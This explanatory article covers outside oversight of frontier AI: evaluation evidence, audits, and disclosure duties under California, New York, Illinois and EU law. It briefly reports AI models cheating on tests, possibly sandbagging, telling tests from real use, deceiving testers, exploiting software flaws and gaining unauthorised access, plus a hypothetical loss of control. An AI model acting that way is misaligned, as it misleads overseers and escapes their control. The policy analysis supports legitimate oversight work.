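# Transparency and independent monitoring of advanced AI systems

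## What does it take to oversee an AI system from outside?

In outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people from outside an AI company try to find out what its systems can do, how those systems behave, and whether the company manages their risks as it has promised. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, program a computer, analyse data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are called frontier developers.

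AI companies' models can hurt people who never chose to use them. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Independent inspectors routinely check aircraft, food and company accounts, which also pose risks to third parties. Advanced AI gets less of this scrutiny, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies.

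### How developers make a model, and what evidence each stage leaves

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer collects text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, filters it, and runs it through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody chooses the weights by hand; an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. After this stage, called pre-training, the developer has the training data, a record of how staff filtered it, and the logs of the computing run. The data matters for safety because it gives some indication of what the model knows. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

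In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specifications. The evidence from this stage is mostly evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some of what the company learns is never written down. The engineers who ran the tests may remember which results surprised them, which tests they dropped and who argued for a delay, and an outsider can learn this only by interviewing them.

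Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this chain of thought can reveal things that don't appear in the final answer. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating on the tests and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also record its internal activity, the values that its artificial neurons take on as it works. Using these values to explain a particular output is much harder, and Bengio and colleagues judge the available methods unreliable.

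The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters, web access and tools for acting on a computer. It may use the resulting system internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it. Internal use leaves logs of what the AI did on the company's machines, alerts from monitoring software, and minutes or messages that show who approved what. Public release adds complaints, reports of misuse and the experience of millions of users. Ordinary researchers usually can't query the model until then.

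None of this evidence is conclusive, even for the developers who hold it. Test scores from before release poorly predict how a model behaves in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A developer can therefore publish everything it knows and still be wrong about its model.

### Why outsiders start at a disadvantage

Hardly anyone can reproduce a frontier model the way a well-funded skeptic can repeat a drug trial. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer for both the model and the records about it. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so their public products can be a poor guide to what they have.

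The developer decides which of its findings to publish, and it profits from looking safe. A company that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressure can reach a company's own safety staff, whose managers may want a narrower investigation or an early sign-off to meet a launch date.

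An AI developer can mislead the public by lying about its system's risks or by avoiding tests that might reveal them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), an early case for outside scrutiny of large language models (LLMs), illustrates the first with the tobacco industry, where companies concealed evidence of harm and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. A developer that avoids such tests has no worrying results to hide. Even a conscientious developer will miss a lot, because a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than any team can try. Outsiders can help with both problems. They can catch false claims by comparing them with records, but finding unknown flaws takes people with other expertise and a motive to break the system.

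Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Training methods are trade secrets, a full description of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, and companies already withhold details of how their models might assist in chemical or biological attacks. But when a published document leaves something out, readers can't tell from the document whether the company did so for security or for convenience.

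Careful developers also lose when customers cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, because rivals can make the same claims without paying for as much testing. Brundage and colleagues use this argument to explain why companies might welcome outside checks. The argument is plausible for business customers and insurers, who can ask for proof before they sign a contract, but weaker for harms to people who are not party to one.

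### Disclosure, verification and enforcement

Proposals for making AI companies more open mix three activities. Disclosure means the developer states something about its models or conduct. Verification means somebody else checks whether the statement is true. Enforcement means a false statement or broken promise has consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop.

An invented example shows how they depend on one another. Suppose a company called Alder publishes the sentence "an automated monitor reads every action that our AI agents take inside the company". An automated monitor is software, often an AI model, that flags suspicious behaviour, and an agent is an AI system that acts on a computer by itself. In fact, Alder switched the monitor off for one research team for six weeks because it slowed the team down.

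If Alder only publishes a promise, readers cannot tell a false one from a true one. If Alder had instead published nothing but let an outside assessor read its logs, she would find the gap. But she could not call it a broken promise, because Alder never made one, and if her contract bound her to silence, nobody else would hear of it. If Alder publishes a promise and the assessor is free to report, the gap becomes public and Alder apologises. But if nothing further happens, Alder can switch the monitor off again next spring and face only a few days of bad press.

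A law that fines false statements would change that calculation, but only if the regulator could detect them. Without access to the logs, it would have to wait for a leak. Fines can even make disclosure worse, because a company that fears them and has no duty to be specific will write that it "monitors its agents appropriately", which is too vague to prove false.

Outside evaluators can seldom verify claims about an AI system without relying partly on what the developer tells them. In its GPT-5 work, METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR chose the questions and ran its own tests, so OpenAI was not simply vouching for itself. But part of METR's conclusion still depended on statements it had taken on trust.

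When a client withholds records without a good reason, financial auditors may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions in the same way. This would give developers a reason to answer auditors' questions, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to compel an answer. That is one reason they leave it to governments to set minimum rules and handle final enforcement.

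### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes human control of AI from human oversight, though laws and company documents often promise them as if they were the same thing. Control operates before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Examples include a sealed computing environment and a rule that a person must approve each payment. Oversight happens after the event or through management and policy. It detects failures, gets them repaired, or gives the people in charge a reason to avoid the next one. Examples include accident reports, audits and liability for damage.

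Testing a model before release also counts as oversight under this scheme, even though it happens early. A test can find a weakness, but preventing harm requires someone to retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the launch. Similarly, a regulator's order to withdraw a model works only when the company cuts off access.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory inspector who rejects faulty goods. The inspection is a control if the inspector is considered part of the production line, but oversight if the line is considered a separate machine. This choice determines who must document the inspection and answer for it.

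Outside bodies do not run the developer's computers, so their role is mostly oversight, and they often learn of a failure after it has happened. This delay matters more when the damage can't be undone. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer it spots the next morning, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. Manheim and Homewood therefore consider after-the-fact oversight insufficient to prevent a loss of control over an AI system, though it can still discourage carelessness, stop a company from repeating a mistake and warn its competitors.

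An overseer must be able to notice failures, which takes some understanding of the system and often a purpose-built instrument, much as a driver needs a speedometer to judge speed well. For AI, these instruments include logs, tests and tools for reading a model's reasoning, and the developer controls most of them. A reviewer who lacks them, or who cannot interpret what they record, can do little more than appear to supervise the system.

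### Who needs to know what

Information that serves one audience can be useless or dangerous to another. According to Anderljung and colleagues, people outside a company need to learn what a model can do, how reliably it follows its users' and developers' intentions, and what effects it has on the world. Users need this information to choose a product, and civil society groups need it to do research and campaign. A public account can cover all of it in general terms, but it should not explain how to get past a safeguard.

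Governments need more information than the public does, and they need some of it in confidence. An agency that receives incident reports from several companies can see a pattern that no single company would notice, and officials who work on weapons can judge details that no one should publish. Assessors who work under confidentiality agreements need logs, internal test results, minutes of decisions, time with the staff, and sometimes the model's weights. They owe the public a conclusion, with enough of the reasoning for readers to judge it.

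A court examining a past harm needs to establish what the company knew, when it knew it and whether it took reasonable care, and both sides must be able to challenge the evidence. A safety report written for the public helps little with that. Dated records are more useful, and an independent audit done before the harm may be too. Brundage and colleagues expect such audits to serve as evidence of care.

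A pilot project in early 2026 tested the use of separate private and public versions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a single public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. The public report opens with a statement on redactions, according to which METR left out no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

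That statement is useful because it tells readers, who cannot see what is missing, whether someone who did see it thought it mattered. They still have to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself calls subjective. The terms also allowed any company to leave the project without public notice, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. If one had left, the public would not have known why it was absent.

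### From openness to auditing

In 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues made their case, outside scrutiny of frontier models rested mainly on goodwill. Fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for external testing, and Britain had put £100 million into a government task force. The paper treats good governance as partly an information problem: reliable facts are far from sufficient for it but close to necessary, and policymakers should not take all of theirs from the developers. It sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE:

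- access to the models and to information about them
- a searching attitude, so that assessors go beyond standard tests
- proportionality, with more scrutiny for riskier models
- independence from the developer
- resources, including time and computing power
- expertise

Several requirements for outside oversight come from failures in other industries. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and Enron's auditors, who were not independent of its management, missed a continuing fraud. The paper concludes that bad scrutiny can be worse than none, because it creates a false sense of security. It also calls for at least six months of outside testing before each frontier release.

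*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up this general idea for legislators as "trust but verify". California's frontier AI law followed, and New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the approach lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get powers to check. It responds to what they call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed. A law that produces evidence is therefore a reasonable first step. They say California still needs to strengthen verification.

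Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that public transparency cannot close the gap even if companies become much more open. Many of the facts that matter are legitimately secret, and the published ones often take an expert to interpret. Companies also have a conflict of interest when reporting on themselves, however much detail they give. Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to grow because developers may keep some dangerous systems in-house and publish less about others to avoid helping criminals. Systems are also becoming more complex, so observers can learn less from a final output about how it was produced, and more capable models may be better at deceiving their testers or deliberately doing badly on tests. They propose frontier AI audits, in which independent experts examine non-public evidence, check the developer's claims, compare its practices with a standard, and publish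 their conclusions. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive a full report, and everybody else a shortened one. The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

The paper's diagnosis is convincing. Auditing reduces the problem of trust but also shifts some of it, because readers must now trust the auditor, and auditors can fail, as Enron's did. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if audits became normal. The paper acknowledges that audits cost money, need agreed standards that are not yet detailed enough, and can become box-ticking. It does not present auditing as a substitute for openness. Auditors need developers to make specific claims, because vague ones leave little to test.

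## What must developers disclose today, and to whom?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of this evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and the first parts of Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine them a year later. The state laws rely mainly on documents that developers post on their own websites, whereas under the European rules developers send the most detailed document to a regulator.

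### California's template

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers adopt a safety protocol and report incidents. He agreed with its goals but opposed its solution, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

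SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

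Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new model available to others. A smaller developer only has to give a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, so its report can contain almost nothing about safety. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety rules. It can include all of this in the system card that developers commonly publish with a model.

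Those safety rules make up the frontier AI framework, which only large developers have to write. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading human control. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition excludes a chatbot that harms thousands of users one at a time.

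Large developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that this makes the commitments legally binding. But the state doesn't decide how strict the commitments should be, and a developer may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public may therefore learn of a weaker commitment only after the company has begun to apply it.

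Other information goes only to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the office will publish only an annual overview of incidents, without naming companies.

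A developer may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety in its public documents. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. This penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company with a huge model but little revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under it for failing to do so.

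### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, before California's became law. The original version covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version adopted the definition and much of the text of California's law. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

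Some small changes in New York's wording could have large effects. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it, which gives the state a better basis for rejecting a vague framework. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by investigating slowly.

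The RAISE Act also creates a permanent office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement there every two years, naming their contacts and major owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. It can also write new rules, for example to require more information after an incident. Under SB 53, by contrast, California's agencies recommend changes in the law's main definitions to the legislature.

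The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, and to renew their disclosure statements every year. It also requires machine-readable risk summaries, which would let researchers compare many models without copying figures out of PDFs. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Illinois's requirement to publish a framework also starts only in 2028, though any developer large enough to need one should already have published it for California.

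### The European rules

The AI Act regulates providers, the companies that place a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it and adopt a copyright policy. Providers must also prepare technical documentation covering, for example, the model's design, training process, computing use and energy consumption. On request, they must give this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They must give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

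The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", whatever the provider's revenue. They must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also add models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding that number.

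The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more specific ways to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, as Kodama and Chen explain, but the company must show by other means that it complies and can expect more requests for information and access.

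The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. This report must contain much more than a Californian transparency report. It describes how the company built the model and has used it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It also gives the principles the model should follow and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Most usefully for a regulator, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

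The Code also allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people might get around. The company chooses its own criteria, which makes the rule less strict, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can demand more evidence.

Until August 2026, the AI Office had no power to fine anyone, and it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August it gained powers to request documents, obtain access to models for testing, and order providers to correct problems or reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for breaking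 the underlying rules, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other rules in the Act, those on high-risk AI systems. That proposal does not directly affect the new powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

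| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations for systemic risk; no revenue threshold |
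| **Public** | Framework; transparency report | Same, with a more detailed framework; list of large developers | As in California, plus machine-readable summaries, redacted audit report and list of large developers | Summary of training content |
| **To government** | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Same, plus disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus yearly disclosure statement | Notice of the model; Model Report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
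| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | AI Office |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

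### Following one model through the rules

Suppose Alder, the invented company that switched off its monitor, earns $3 billion a year, operates in all three states and the EU, and has signed the Code. In January 2027 it decides to train a model called Birch with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its frontier AI framework is already on its website, because California requires one. It has also filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. These contain facts about the company and its owners but nothing about Birch.

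The European Commission is the first authority Alder must notify about Birch. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, so if Alder approves the plan for Birch on 1 February, its notice is due by 15 February. The state laws don't require developers to give notice that they have begun a large training run.

By June, Birch works and Alder's engineers start using it to write software, but the company's website still doesn't mention it. Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. Alder could therefore let an assessor test Birch for months without publishing anything. If Alder assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of Birch, it would send the three states a confidential summary, normally every three months. The Commission treats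 some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when that use is essential to a service the company sells, and Alder's European duties might then start earlier.

Alder plans to release Birch to customers on 15 September. It must send the Model Report to the AI Office before that date. By the release date, it must also publish two documents on its website: the transparency report, which includes the risk summaries, and the summary of training content. One document can satisfy all three states if it includes a machine-readable version of the risk summaries. Alder gives separate technical information to companies that build on Birch, and keeps the fuller technical file until the AI Office asks for it. Alder doesn't need approval from any of these authorities to release Birch.

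On Monday 4 October, a European water utility that uses Birch to run its pumps loses control of Birch. A city's water supply fails and a hospital patient dies. Alder learns of this the same day. If more lives are in danger, the state laws give Alder until Tuesday to warn a suitable authority. Kodama and Chen list the Code's reporting deadlines by type of harm. Alder has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death, so its first report must reach the AI Office by Wednesday 6 October. It must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday, and to California, where it has its headquarters, by 19 October.

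After its first European report, Alder also has to send updates at least every four weeks while the case is open, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The states require only a short initial statement, which a company may amend later. None of the three state laws would make Alder's incident reports public. Ordinary Californians might first see the incident officially recorded as one of the cases counted in an anonymous annual total.

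Illinois's remaining duties begin in 2028, and Alder must hire its first auditor under them. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose that Alder's framework contains the false sentence about the automated monitor that reads every action. Once all the laws apply in full, switching the monitor off could cost Alder up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total, which is 0.1% of its revenue. If the failure also broke the European rules, the Commission could fine it up to $90 million. If officials suspected a problem, they could request the monitoring records and fine Alder separately for a misleading reply. In California, somebody would probably first have to discover that the monitor was off, through an employee, a leak or an accident, and then persuade the attorney general to investigate.

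### Why California relied on disclosure

SB 53 doesn't require any particular safety test. The arguments for leaving tests out are that developers have greater expertise and that a test written into law in 2025 might be useless by 2027. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 instead makes publishing these frameworks compulsory, lists the topics they must cover, and penalizes developers who violate their own frameworks.

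This design makes it easier for the attorney general to win a case over a broken commitment, because the state only has to show that the company said it would do something and didn't. It does not have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented a disaster, or even that it was a good idea. The drawback is that companies have an incentive to promise little. New York addresses this by requiring detail, but California's wording does not.

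Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for later laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that some of the risks have become concrete since SB 53 passed. AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A legislature that waited for such events before requiring reports would have had to learn about them from the press. This reasoning has fairly broad support. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

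SB 53 so far falls short of the plan to "trust but verify." California receives reports, can sue and protects employees who speak up, but the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. The EU can do both, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen verification and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They argue that early decisions, such as how much detail a framework needs, will shape the system for years. Contributors and advisers to their study have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its advice comes from people close to both the state government and the developers.

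### Cost, patchwork and federal preemption

The thresholds in these laws address much of critics' worry that paperwork will slow companies down and favour those that can afford lawyers. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model has no duties under the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. In Europe, a company that modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and the Code lets small signatories submit less detailed reports.

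The companies that remain had already written many of the documents they need. Their new costs are modest next to the price of a training run. These come from quick incident reports, regular summaries, fees in two states and Illinois's annual audit, which is probably the largest item. A more serious complaint about the thresholds is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still have only the lighter duties. The California legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

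States have so far mostly copied one another's frontier AI laws, despite the complaint that fifty states could write fifty different ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template, and their definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are almost identically worded. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating frontier models. The remaining differences concern deadlines, forms and recipients, and a company can handle most of them by meeting the strictest version everywhere. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

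The three states' laws could still diverge. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, California may change its threshold, and Illinois's agency has to suggest updates every year. If each state adjusts the computing threshold separately, companies will face the patchwork that critics predict. Copying also spreads mistakes, since New York and Illinois end up with the same badly drafted definitions as California.

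Many of the same critics want Congress to preempt the state laws, meaning to replace or block them with a federal one. Their case has some force, because developers train a model once for the whole country, and federal agencies have the secret intelligence and the experts on the gravest risks, such as biological weapons and foreign theft of model weights. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law under the US Constitution, but Congress has been reluctant to block state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

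State leaders reply that they are filling a gap in federal law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

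The state laws also let compliance with a federal standard replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, a developer could meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state had recognised as at least roughly as strict, though it would still have to send New York copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required comparable independent audits. These clauses reduce duplication, but each state still decides for itself whether a federal standard is strict enough, and a preemptive federal law could take that decision away.

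Whether a federal law should replace the state laws therefore depends largely on what Congress would enact. A federal law with equivalent duties and a regulator able to check compliance would be better than three state laws, since it would cover companies wherever they operate and bring in expertise that the states lack. Preemption without such duties would leave the public with only what developers chose to publish and any information that became public through the European rules. The uniformity that critics want is a good reason to pass a strong federal law, but it does little to justify removing the state laws before one exists.

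## How much do published safety documents reveal?

A company's published documents usually show which dangers it tested for and what it concluded, but they seldom give enough detail for readers to repeat a test or tell whether the company kept a promise. The two main documents are the company-wide frontier AI framework and the system card for each model. Several groups of researchers now score what companies publish, and most companies score poorly.

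### What the scorecards measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure, though it covers only openness. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about the making of their main models, the models themselves and their use after release. The researchers asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves for six companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024.

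Part of that fall may have come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies between editions. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are, so a company could publish full details of a badly protected model and still score well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade safety practices as well. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to June 2026 and sent nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and weighting them as they saw fit. No company got higher than a C+. The table shows the overall grades and those for the two areas most closely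 related to disclosure.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | B- | Yes |
| **Meta** | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | D- | D- | D | No |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | D | No |
| **xAI** | F | D | D | Yes |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | D- | No |
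| **Mistral** | F | F | D- | No |

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company with weak practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them. Its grades for companies also partly reflect policy positions, because one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now.

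Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked only at frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what companies have promised, so a company gets no credit for doing more than that. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades, so the two sets of grades confirm each other less than they seem to.

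The percentages are low partly because the comparison with much older industries is demanding. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best practices found among the 12 developers. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

### Recurring gaps

A test result can mislead when readers don't know how the company ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's maker, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and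 o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first format may have been too easy to show the difference. OpenAI did mention the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment, but few readers would have guessed how much the format mattered.

The same study found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though one comparison is rough because the experts had faced a harder version of the test. Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example question. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so ordinary practice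 was probably worse. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of published results for language models, 78% of the results lack at least one detail about the set-up needed to rerun the test.

Thresholds in frameworks are often too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed one. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and that many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Some thresholds have become vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up research and development. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The later one refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

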